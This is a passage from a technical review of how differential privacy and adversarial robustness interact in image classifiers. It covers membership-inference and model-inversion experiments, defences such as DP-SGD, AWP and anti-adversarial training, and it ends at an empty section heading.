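The result is only an upper bound, so the loss under attack need not rise with the noise even though the bound does. Xu and Chen also do not compare the bound with the loss of the same network trained without noise. They do prove a lower bound on the expected ordinary loss, and this bound increases with σₙ². It also applies to the loss under attack, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. This shows that noise makes the network worse at its task, but not that an attacker gains more from each change.

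The setting is also narrow. The features are at right angles to one another and to the patch noise, and are large compared with both the patch noise and the privacy noise. Each training batch contains a fixed share of the dataset. Xu and Chen also assume that the loss on every possible test input stays above a positive constant.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, studied a similar two-layer network and found a case in which privacy noise helps. When the signal in the data is weak but not too weak, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise in the training records. It reaches a very low training loss but still misclassifies at least 11% of new inputs. Gradient descent with privacy noise, stopped early, learns the signal instead and does well on new inputs. This theorem concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it doesn't contradict Xu and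 Chen's bound on the loss under attack.

### A proved cost in training data

For a simpler learning problem, *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proved that learning both privately and robustly requires more training examples than doing either alone. A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. In the paper's setting, inputs have length at most 1, and some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes with margin γ, meaning that every input is at least γ away from it. The learner must find a classifier that withstands changes of length up to 0.9γ.

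A learner that only has to be robust, or only has to be private, needs about 1/γ² training records, where γ is the margin. A learner that has to be both, with a privacy guarantee that has δ = 0, needs at least on the order of d/ε records, where d is the number of coordinates and ε is the privacy parameter. With a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, 1/γ² is 100 and d is 10,000, though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

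The proof starts from a set of K nearly perpendicular directions, where K can grow exponentially with d. For each direction, Ghazi and colleagues define a data source that produces only two inputs, a positive one at distance 1.01γ along the direction and a negative one equally far the opposite way. The positive input from one source is less than 1.8γ from the negative input of any other, so the regions of radius 0.9γ around them overlap, and no classifier can be robust for two sources at once.

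Replacing a fixed training set of n records with data from another source changes at most n records, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^{εn}. The learner usually succeeds on data from each source, so on the fixed training set it must return a classifier that is robust for that source with probability at least roughly e^{−εn}. These K results are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Therefore n must be at least about log(K)/ε, which is proportional to d/ε. The argument fails without the robustness requirement, because one classifier can then be correct for many sources.

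If δ is small but not zero, the requirement drops to the order of √d/γ records, or 1,000 in the example. That bound applies only to learners that must return a linear classifier. For other learners, Ghazi and colleagues do not prove that combining robustness and privacy requires extra records. They also give algorithms that nearly match their lower bounds, so a developer with enough data can have both.

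The theorem also implies that, with too few records, a learner that reliably produces robust classifiers for all such data cannot be ε-differentially private. This rules out a proof of safety at that ε, but it does not mean that a practical attack on a robust model can identify a record.

### Robustness to corrupted records

Statisticians call an estimator robust if it stays accurate when some of its data are false. Robustness in this sense is closely related to differential privacy. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call an estimator τ-robust if its error usually stays within a chosen bound even after an adversary replaces a fraction τ of the records.

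A private estimator automatically has some of this robustness. Suppose ε = 0.1 and an adversary replaces 10 of 1,000 records. Each replacement multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^0.1, so all ten multiply it by at most e, or about 2.7. If the estimator was badly wrong 1% of the time before, it is badly wrong at most 2.7% of the time afterwards. In general, this protection holds for up to about 1/ε corrupted records.

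Asi and colleagues also convert robust estimators into private ones. For each possible answer t, they count the fewest records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return t. They pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · count/2). For example, the median of the numbers from 1 to 9 is 5, and making it 7 takes two changes, so at ε = 1 the answer 7 is e^{−1}, or 37%, as likely as 5. This would not work with the mean, because changing one number can move the mean anywhere, so every wrong answer would be equally likely.

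For problems with one unknown number, Asi and colleagues prove that the best achievable errors for robust and private estimators match up to logarithmic factors when τ is about 1/(nε). With more unknowns, the errors match less closely, and Asi and colleagues' method may be too slow to run. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same conversion and made it efficient for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of normally distributed data. They warn that the best robust estimator does not always give the best private one. Researchers still use both directions of the link, as in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026).

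A robust estimator is not private without such a conversion. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness makes sense only for data from a reasonably well-behaved source. A private estimator also has to hide both ordinary records and outliers.

*Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) describes some private estimators whose influence function is unbounded. The influence function measures how strongly a tiny amount of contamination can pull an estimate in the limit of unlimited data. For example, an estimator could average the records after capping extreme ones at a threshold that rises slowly with the size of the dataset. With suitable noise, it would be private at every size, yet it would approach the ordinary mean, which has unbounded influence. This seems to conflict with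 the result that private estimators are robust because the two results use different definitions of robustness.

Neither definition is closely related to adversarial examples. Data corruption changes records before training, while an adversarial example is an input changed after training. A classifier that a developer fixed before seeing any data is perfectly private and perfectly stable against corruption, because no change to the training records can affect it. Its decision boundary could still be so close to every input that a small change to the input would change its classification.

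### Which theorems disagree

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once each result is sorted by what it keeps private and what it makes robust.

| Result | Whose privacy | Robust to changes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes | Training records, by average loss gap | The input |
| Xu and Chen | Training records, by DP-SGD | The input |
| Ghazi and colleagues | Training records, by differential privacy | The input |
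| Asi and colleagues | Training records, by differential privacy | The training records |
| Lecuyer and colleagues | Nobody's; the inequality applies to pixels | The input |
| Jin and colleagues | The person whose input the model labels | The input |

Lecuyer's group derives robustness from differential privacy, and Ghazi's group finds a drawback to combining the two. Both results can hold for the same network. A developer could train it with DP-SGD and then add a PixelDP noise layer. Only the training noise would protect the records, and only the noise layer would certify the predictions.

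Only the first three rows deal with the privacy of training records and resistance to adversarial examples together. Their results differ most for small training sets, where adversarial training can reduce membership risk in Hayes's model, but no learner can be both robust and differentially private in Ghazi and colleagues' setting. Both theorems can be true because Hayes averages over records from one source of data, while Ghazi and colleagues require a guarantee for every record and every source that fits their assumptions. Hayes's training rule is deterministic, so changing one record can flip a weight with certainty. The models that Hayes calls more private therefore have no differential privacy guarantee at any finite ε.

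## Experiments on whether robust training exposes training data

In Hayes's theorem, adversarial training can raise or lower membership risk, so experiments are needed to find out what it does to networks trained in practice. Most later work starts from the experiment by Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They ran membership inference attacks on networks trained with six defences against adversarial examples and on ordinary networks trained on the same data.

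### Six defences and a very simple attack

Three of the defences use adversarial examples generated during training. The first is standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). The second, distributional adversarial training, replaces the fixed limit on the size of a change with a penalty that grows with the size. The third, difference-based training, penalises differences between the network's scores for the original and changed inputs. The other three defences, which are verifiable, compute an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change could cause and adjust the weights to lower that bound.

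The main datasets were CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes) and Yale Face (2,414 photographs of 38 people under different lighting). The attacker receives an image that is equally likely to come from the training set (a member) or the test set (a non-member) and must decide which, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

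The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the network labels the record correctly. If A_train and A_test are the network's accuracies on the two sets, the attack is right about a member with probability A_train and about a non-member with probability 1 − A_test. Its accuracy is therefore

½·A_train + ½·(1 − A_test) = ½ + ½·(A_train − A_test)

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 100% of its training images and 95% of its test images, so this attack would be right 52.5% of the time. The PGD-trained network correctly labelled 99% and 87%, so the attack would be right 56% of the time.

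An attacker who also sees the network's scores can do much better by guessing that an image was in the training set when the confidence in its correct label is above a threshold. This attack was 57.4% accurate against the ordinary network and 74.9% accurate against the robust one. The robust network therefore leaks membership mostly through its scores. It labels most test images correctly, but with less confidence than it has on its training images.

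Song and colleagues added two attacks designed for robust networks. In the first, which requires white-box access, the attacker runs PGD on the record and applies the threshold to the network's confidence on the altered version. The second works on verifiably trained networks. The attacker uses the defence's verification method to compute a lower bound on the network's confidence under any permitted change, then applies the threshold to that bound. Tests of the PGD attack showed that the attacker needs only an approximate value for the size limit used in training.

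The table gives the accuracy of the best of these threshold attacks against each network.

| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable (leakiest of three) | 76.1% | 52.7% | not run on the full set |

Each threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy, so these figures describe a well-informed attacker. The attacker's advantage, defined as twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, was up to 4.5 times as large for robust networks as for ordinary ones on Yale Face, 2 times on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

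On Fashion-MNIST, all three verifiable defences leaked less than ordinary training, an exception to Song and colleagues' conclusion that all six defences raise membership risk. They attribute this to poor fit, since these networks correctly labelled fewer than 90% of their training images. To test that explanation, they cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a fifth of its size so that one of the verifiable methods could fit it. Attack accuracy was then 71.5% against the ordinary network and up to 78.5% against the verifiable one.

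They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with PixelDP, the noise-layer method from Lecuyer's group. The attack was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary network, so the training records were more exposed than usual. PixelDP's guarantee does not cover training records.

### Why a robust network might leak more

Song and colleagues offer three explanations. The most familiar is a larger generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training records and on new ones. Robust training tends to lower test accuracy more than training accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the gap grew from 5 points to 12.

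Another possible explanation is that each training record has more influence on a robust network, which has to fit the neighbourhood around the record too. To check this, the researchers removed ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, retrained the robust and ordinary networks without them, and measured how much each network's confidence on those images changed. Over six rounds, covering 60 images, the robust network's confidence changed more than the ordinary network's. Those 60 images are a small sample of the 50,000 in the training set, and with only one retraining per group, some of the change may be chance variation between training runs.

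The remaining explanation is that developers can enforce robustness only around the records they have. Under PGD attack, the robust CIFAR-10 network still labelled 96.1% of its training images correctly, but only 46.6% of its test images. An attacker could perturb each record and guess "member" if the network still labels it correctly. The formula for the simplest attack, with these accuracies in place of the ordinary ones, puts this attack's accuracy at 74.7%. The confidence threshold achieved 75.7%, so on this network the failure of robustness to generalise is enough to account for nearly all of the measured leak.

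Stronger robust training made attacks more accurate, as these explanations predict. When Song and colleagues raised the largest permitted change from 2/255 of the pixel range to 4/255 and then 8/255, attack accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.4% and then 75.7%. Networks with more capacity also leaked more, because they could fit the perturbed training images more closely.

### Is it only overfitting?

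The extra leakage in these measurements may come from overfitting rather than from robustness itself. Any network that overfits leaks information about which examples it was trained on, and adversarial training as researchers usually run it overfits badly. If overfitting accounts for all of the extra leakage, a developer could remove that leakage by controlling the overfitting and still keep the robustness.

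Some evidence suggests that robust training need not increase leakage. Song and colleagues added a regularisation term to PGD training that makes the network's outputs on perturbed images resemble its outputs on the originals. Compared with plain PGD training on Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy on adversarial images from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the accuracy of membership inference attacks from 64.5% to 51.5%. The regularised network also leaked less than an ordinarily trained one, but it was less accurate on unaltered test images (87.0% against 92.2%). On Yale Face, the same method reduced membership inference accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, still well above the ordinary network's 55.9%.

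Stopping training early may also help. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) tracked networks over 200 epochs, or passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Attack accuracy rose steadily against the adversarially trained network, but exceeded attack accuracy against the undefended network only after about 100 epochs. Earlier work by Rice, Wong and Kolter, which Hayes cites, found that early stopping limits the overfitting of robustness.

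Training on more data reduces how much both robust and ordinary networks leak about their training data, but it doesn't remove the difference between them. Hayes trained both kinds on subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a loss threshold. With 200 to 500 training images, the robust networks were more resistant than the ordinary ones. Both kinds became harder to attack as the training set grew, but the ordinary networks improved faster.

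A fairer test of the critic's view compares robust and ordinary networks whose generalisation gaps are about the same. Song and colleagues did not set out to do this, but their results contain two such pairs:

- **Smartphone sensors.** They trained small networks to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion readings. The gap was 3.4 points for the ordinary network and 3.6 for the robust one. The confidence attack was right 55.4% and 58.3% of the time.
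- **A fifth of CIFAR-10.** A network verifiably trained to withstand very small changes had a gap of 26.9 points, slightly narrower than the ordinary network's 28.0. The confidence attack was still more accurate against it, at 76.1% compared with 71.5%.

A related experiment varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images to which PGD was applied. As that share rose from half to all, the confidence attack's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.9%. The gap between training and test accuracy stayed at 12 to 13 points on unmodified images but widened from 33 to 49 points on adversarial ones.

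So the gap on unaltered inputs does not explain everything. The critic can reply that these networks overfit in their robustness, which is still overfitting, so the dispute is partly about what counts as overfitting. Developers need to know whether they can change training so that robustness generalises better, and the regularisation results suggest that they can.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, treat overfitting and memorisation as separate causes of leakage, because a small average gap between training and test accuracy can hide a few memorised records. They measure memorisation of a record by how much including it in the training set raises the probability that the model labels it correctly. On small synthetic datasets, they built examples of overfitting without memorisation and of memorisation without overfitting.

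### What average accuracy says about a person

An attack's average accuracy shows whether a network leaks at all and is useful for comparing two networks under the same attack, but it reveals little about the risk to any individual. An attack that classifies one record in every thousand with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an average accuracy of only 50.05%, yet it fully exposes the people whose records it classifies with certainty.

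Researchers therefore now prefer to measure the share of training-set members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members (a low false-positive rate). In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), two attacks on CIFAR-100 had nearly the same average accuracy, 76.5% and 76.4%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one found 0.32% of the members and the other found 19.09%. A plain confidence threshold was 75.6% accurate on average but found only 0.08% of the members at that false-positive rate, slightly fewer than random guessing would.

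The confidence threshold fails because it does not account for how hard each record is. Networks tend to be less confident about unusual training records than about easy records outside the training set. A strict threshold therefore picks out easy records and misses the memorised ones, whose owners face the greatest privacy risk. Most of the 2019 results come from attacks that use this kind of threshold.

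Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which calibrates its test to each record. They trained 128 networks with each method, each on a random half of 60,000 images, so that 64 networks trained on any given image and 64 did not. For each image, the attacker converts a network's confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), then fits one normal distribution to the values from networks that trained on the image and another to the values from networks that did not. The attacker then computes the ratio of the target network's likelihood under the first distribution to its likelihood under the second, and guesses "member" if the ratio is high enough.

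The table shows the results at a false positive rate of 0.1%. "Gap" is training accuracy minus test accuracy in percentage points, "robust" is accuracy under PGD attack, and "found" is the share of members that LiRA identifies. TRADES is the difference-based training from the 2019 experiment. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs both the inputs and the weights during training, to make the trained model less sensitive to small weight changes.

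| Training | CIFAR-10 gap | Robust | Found | CIFAR-100 gap | Robust | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2 | 0% | 8.2% | 29.7 | 0% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 17.0 | 38.8% | 23.8% | 48.2 | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 16.2 | 45.2% | 17.9% | 49.0 | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 10.6 | 45.9% | 10.6% | 30.9 | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 11.4 | 48.8% | 12.4% | 44.6 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The 2019 finding holds under the stronger attack, since every robust network here leaked more than the ordinary one. But among the robust networks, more robustness did not mean more leakage. Plain PGD training produced the least robust and leakiest networks on both datasets, and AWP increased robustness while reducing leakage.

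Li and colleagues conclude that leakage and the generalisation gap are less closely related than earlier work suggested. They base this on networks trained with various kinds of data augmentation, such as blending images or adding noise. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the gap and attack success was 0.71 with a confidence attack but only 0.22 with LiRA. For the adversarially trained networks in the table, though, leakage rises closely with the gap, and on CIFAR-10 the five methods rank in the same order on both.

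AWP on CIFAR-100 is the best match for testing the critic's view because its gap is only 1.2 points wider than the ordinary network's. LiRA found 39.9% of the AWP network's members, compared with 34.2% of the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, the difference between AWP and ordinary training was smaller than the variation among AWP networks. Overfitting therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the extra leak in these experiments.

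Li and colleagues also found that records an ordinary network already memorised were about as easy to detect after adversarial training as before. The increase in exposure came from records that were more typical and fairly hard to detect in an ordinary network.

When members are rare, even an attack with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an attacker checks a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, and LiRA has the same true-positive and false-positive rates as on CIFAR-10. Against the PGD-trained network, it would flag 238 members and 999 non-members, so 19% of the people flagged would be members. Against the ordinary network, the share would be 8%. If half the people checked were members, the share for the PGD-trained network would be above 99%.

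A stricter threshold would make accusations more reliable, but the experiments can't show by how much. Li and colleagues also report that LiRA found 10.5% of the PGD network's members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. However, each network had only about 30,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is less than one image. The researchers consider the 0.001% figures unstable and rely on the 0.1% results.

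*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) raises similar doubts about LiRA in general. When developers limit overfitting or start from a network already trained on other data, LiRA loses much of its advantage, and the network's accuracy does not suffer. LiRA's positive predictions also become much less reliable when training members are as rare among the tested records as they would realistically be. The set of records it flags at very strict thresholds changes from run to run, although its ranking of records by risk remains informative. These results should reassure developers of well-regularised networks, but plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 does not produce such networks.

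Whether a correct guess harms anyone also depends on the data. The Yale Face experiment trained on 50 photographs of each of 38 people and tested on other photographs of the same people. A successful attack therefore revealed which lighting conditions the researchers had used for training, but nothing about who took part. If a training set held one medical record per patient, an attack with the same accuracy could reveal a diagnosis.

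### Training for robustness and membership privacy together

The easiest protection is to make the model's scores less revealing without changing its weights. Song and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities. This lowers the confidence on every input without changing any predicted label, and it reduced the accuracy of their attacks. It does not protect against an attacker who uses only the labels.

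Yan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Membership Inference Resistance*, changed the training instead. They noticed that the adversarial examples generated for one image cluster in a small area near it, and suspected that networks overfit to that area. For each adversarial example x_adv of an image x, their method also trains on the point on the opposite side of x:

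x_rs = 2x − x_adv

A reverse-symmetry example changes each pixel by the same amount as the attack, but in the opposite direction. If a pixel has the value 100 and the attack raises it to 108, the reverse-symmetry example has 92. It is as close to the original as the adversarial example, so it should have the same label, and it takes almost no computation to produce. Each round updates the network once on adversarial examples and once on reverse-symmetry examples, and the developer runs half as many rounds.

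On CIFAR-10 with PGD, this reduced membership attack accuracy from 78.9% to 64.9%, compared with 57.7% for an ordinary network. Test accuracy barely changed, going from 87.0% to 86.9% on unaltered images and from 47.3% to 47.1% under attack, while training time fell from 81 hours to 44. Accuracy under attack on the training images fell from 98.4% to 73.7%. The method removed robustness that existed only around the training images, which is the desired result if the leak comes from overfitting.

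The reverse-symmetry examples may not be the important part of the method. Yan and colleagues also tested a simpler method that replaced half of the adversarial examples with unaltered images. With distributional training on CIFAR-10, it leaked less than the reverse-symmetry method (61.5% against 65.6%) and was more accurate and more robust. With difference-based training, it leaked slightly less and was slightly more robust, but was less accurate. The reverse-symmetry method was clearly better on privacy only with PGD, where the simpler method's figure was 72.6%.

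All of these privacy figures are average accuracies of threshold attacks, and a defence can defeat one attack without removing the information. The same problem arises with model inversion. Earlier work found that more robust networks were easier to invert across three families of defences, but adversarially trained networks seemed to leak far less than their robustness predicted. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that a low reconstruction rate may mean either that the network is private or that the attack failed, and argues that the trade-off between privacy and robustness holds more widely when attacks are adapted to the target.

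*DeMem* (2024), a method for reducing memorisation during adversarial training, was tested more stringently than the reverse-symmetry method. Its evaluation used LiRA with 128 networks per training method, as Li and colleagues had done. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, DeMem cut the share of training examples identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 20.3% to 12.4%, while accuracy under attack fell by 0.93%. This removes much of the extra leakage from adversarial training, but 12.4% is still above the 8.2% that Li and colleagues measured for ordinary training in a similar set-up.

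## Experiments on whether privacy protection weakens robustness

Researchers have also tested the reverse effect, by protecting a network for privacy and then measuring how easily an attacker can fool it. They have tested two kinds of protection, DP-SGD and defences against model inversion. DP-SGD guarantees a limit on what the weights reveal about any training record. Model inversion defences usually offer no guarantee, and researchers judge them by how well particular attacks work against them.

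### Networks trained with DP-SGD

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with DP-SGD. The DP-SGD network's privacy guarantee was fairly weak, with ε below 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

The private network was slightly less accurate on unaltered digits (96.5% against 99.1%), and the difference grew under attack. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary network labelled 80.4% of the digits correctly and the private one 60.9%. The private network's lower starting accuracy does not explain this difference, because the ordinary network kept 81% of its original accuracy and the private one only 63%. At 0.3, both networks mislabelled almost every digit.

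They also estimated each test image's distance to the decision boundary by treating the network as linear near the image. The average straight-line distance was 16% shorter for the private network (1.65 against 1.97). On the CIFAR-10 photographs, DP-SGD lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points, so they considered accuracy under attack uninformative and compared only the distances to the boundary. These were about 11% shorter on average for the private network, but the CIFAR-10 figures must contain an error. The average distance measured by largest pixel change (0.268) is greater than the average straight-line distance (0.178), which is impossible because the straight-line length of a change is never less than the largest change to a single pixel.

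Adding more noise made the digit network easier to fool, and so did tightening the clipping at a fixed noise level. The noise result fits Xu and Chen's bound, which grows with the noise. The clipping result fits less well, because the clipping term in their bound shrinks as clipping tightens, but an upper bound cannot rule that result out.

In one experiment, however, Tursynbek and colleagues concluded that privacy training improved robustness. They raised the clipping limit, and the noise along with it, and attacked the networks with FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. As they permitted larger changes to the pixels, accuracy fell and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger clipping limits. But a failing attack would also produce this plateau, since a larger permitted change includes every smaller one, and an attacker who can change the pixels enough to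 erase the digit should defeat any classifier. They report this result only for FGSM, which can miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

Later studies also disagree. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger that found more ways private training can make networks vulnerable, and a 2023 study by Zhang and Bu that found differentially private networks can also be robust. Private training therefore seems to weaken robustness in some settings but not all.

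### Training for both at once

*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a 2024 benchmark, tested DP-Adv, which combines adversarial training with differentially private training. It reports that DP-Adv performs better than other combined methods but lacks a formal privacy guarantee. The benchmark therefore used a membership inference attack to test privacy, and found the resulting networks as private as those trained with differential privacy alone. If so, private training can remove the extra leakage that adversarial training usually causes. But the test covers only one kind of attack, and a stronger one might still reveal a difference.

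The guarantee is missing, but one may still be possible. The privacy proof for DP-SGD relies on clipping to limit each record's influence. The proof still works if each adversarial example depends only on its own record and the current weights, because clipping then limits everything the record contributes. A procedure that mixes records, or uses them in a step without clipping and noise, needs a different proof.

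Keeping a model very simple also limits leakage, but it can make the model easier to fool, according to Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They prove that a decision tree with few leaves can carry only a little information about its training data, but that an attacker can often fool a short list of if-then rules by flipping a few yes-or-no features. A developer who keeps many equally accurate models (a Rashomon set) can switch to another when an attacker learns to fool the first, but someone who sees many of the models can reconstruct the training data more accurately. These results are weak evidence about a single private neural network, because most of them concern decision trees and linear models, and the extra leakage comes from disclosing several models.

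### How an attacker reconstructs a face

The most detailed recent evidence comes from work on model inversion. Torp and colleagues studied networks that recognise celebrities' faces, with one label per person. Their attacker has white-box access and wants to learn what the person with a given label looks like.

Early attackers adjusted the pixels of an image directly until the network labelled it c, but this works poorly on modern deep networks. Attackers now use a generator G, a second network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The generator here had learned from public photographs that included none of the target people. In the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), the main attack in these experiments, the attacker first samples starting values of z. Using the target network T's gradients, the attacker then adjusts z to make the generated face look more like label c:

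ẑ = argmin_z ℓ(T(G(z)), c)

After 50 steps, the attacker selects the most convincing results. The generator keeps every candidate looking like a face, and the target network provides information about whose face it should be.

The researchers measure leakage by running the reconstructions through a separate classifier, Inception-v3, which they trained to recognise the same people. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions for which this classifier's top prediction is the right person. It was 88.2% for an undefended ResNet-152 (a 152-layer image network) trained on the 530 people in the FaceScrub dataset. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

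### Three defences and the usual explanation

Torp and colleagues concentrated on three defences:

- **MID** (mutual information defence) adds a penalty to the training loss for information that the network's internal features carry about the input image.
- **BiDO** (bilateral dependency optimisation) penalises statistical dependence between the inputs and the internal features, and rewards dependence between the features and the correct labels.
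- **TL-DMI** (a transfer-learning defence) starts from a network trained on public images, freezes its early layers, and trains only the later layers on the private photographs.

Researchers had generally explained all three as reducing the information a network holds about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

The researchers first measured dependence with the same statistic that BiDO penalises. BiDO's standard settings did not lower it. They then changed the settings until the statistic fell from about 72 to below 10 in three of the network's four main blocks. The modified network still leaked 81.5%, slightly more than the 78.0% for standard BiDO.

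In the second test, they shuffled the training labels at random. The network memorised them, with 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set, yet the attack failed to produce recognisable likenesses. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't enable inversion, but each label now covered photographs of unrelated people, so there was no single face to recover. The same network would be very exposed to membership inference. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels and guessed "member" whenever the network's prediction matched the label would be right more than 99% of the time.

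Finally, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The attack was still 59.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% against a similarly accurate undefended network trained on complete images. The generator can fill in a plausible face from the little the network learned. These results strongly suggest that reducing a network's information about its training images is not enough to stop inversion.

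### Less leakage, lower robustness

Torp and colleagues proposed that the defences work by changing which features a network relies on. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label on new images, but people can't see them and tiny changes can reverse them. For example, a faint texture might be more common in one person's photographs than in another's. A network that identifies people by such textures can be accurate, and an attacker who inverts it recovers textures instead of a recognisable face, but the network should also be easy to fool.

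They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. Nearly every network scored 0% at the usual limit of 8/255 of the pixel range, with or without a defence, so they repeated the test with much smaller changes. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy (PPA) | Robust at 0.0025 | Robust at 0.0005 | Robust at 0.00001 |
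|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

Lower leakage goes with lower robustness here, most clearly at size 0.0005. The pattern is less consistent on CelebA, a second set of celebrity faces. ResNet-18 with MID leaked less than the undefended network (38.6% against 63.4%) and was less robust at the two smaller sizes, as the theory predicts, but it was more robust at 0.0025 (16.8% against 8.4%).

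The practical loss of robustness is much smaller than it appears in the table. One brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. All three changes are smaller than that, so an ordinary image file cannot store them. The experiment is useful for learning which features a network relies on. But an undefended network already has almost no protection against realistic attacks, so a developer who adds TL-DMI to it loses very little protection.

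### What a regression across defences can show

To test the relationship across all their networks, Torp and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

leakage = β₀ + β₁·(ordinary accuracy) + β₂·A(0.0025) + β₃·A(0.0005) + β₄·A(0.00001) + error

Here A(r) is accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of size r. The regression explained 93% of the variation in leakage between networks, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Ordinary accuracy explained almost no additional variation once the regression included robust accuracy.

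The analysis covered only 18 networks, of which four were undefended and 14 used MID, BiDO or one of two strengths of TL-DMI. The two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, belong to the same family, and both datasets contain celebrity faces. With five coefficients and 18 related networks, a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. All six networks that used TL-DMI had 0% robust accuracy at 0.0025 and leaked relatively little, so this one defence may account for much of the relationship.

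The linear regression also fit less well under a second inversion attack, IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's internal features as well as its input. It accounted for 63% of the variation, and robustness at 0.0005 contributed almost nothing. Even under PPA, the estimate of the trade-off was imprecise. In a version of the regression designed for percentages, one point less leakage corresponded to 5.4 points less robust accuracy at 0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 58.3.

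A regression like this can show that leakage and robustness tend to fall together, but not that one causes the other. For example, TL-DMI freezes part of the network, which could reduce leakage and robustness independently. Torp and colleagues say their regressions do not prove causation, and they ran a separate experiment to test for it.

### Anti-adversarial training

For that experiment they designed a training method that deliberately makes networks depend on non-robust features, which they call anti-adversarial training (AT-AT). Its objective is

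min_θ E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) + λ · min_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y′) ]

where y is the correct label, y′ is a different label chosen at random, and λ sets the strength of the second term. For a photograph of Alice, the developer might draw the label "Bob" and search for a tiny change δ that makes the current network answer "Bob". Ordinary adversarial training would then teach the network to answer "Alice" despite the change. AT-AT teaches it to answer "Bob". The visible face is still Alice's, so the network can lower this part of the loss only by giving more weight to the invisible change. The first term keeps it accurate on unaltered photographs.

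They trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to ordinary training (λ = 0) and five to AT-AT (λ = 0.04). Average attack accuracy was 84% for the first group and 6.5% for the second, a difference far too large to be chance variation between training runs. In the main comparison, an AT-AT network kept 93.9% ordinary accuracy but had 0% robust accuracy at 0.0005. In comparisons of single networks, attack accuracy also fell from 49.7% to 4.9% on CelebA and from 89.0% to 5.8% with a different architecture, DenseNet-169.

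The experiment is good evidence that AT-AT reduces leakage under these attacks. It is less direct evidence that non-robust features are the reason, because the researchers changed the training loss and not the features themselves. The extra loss term could have made the network's gradients less useful to the attacker in some other way. The experiment also does not show that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI protect faces by the same means. The causal claim for those defences still depends on the regression and the failure of the usual explanation.

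### Stronger attacks and a different evaluator

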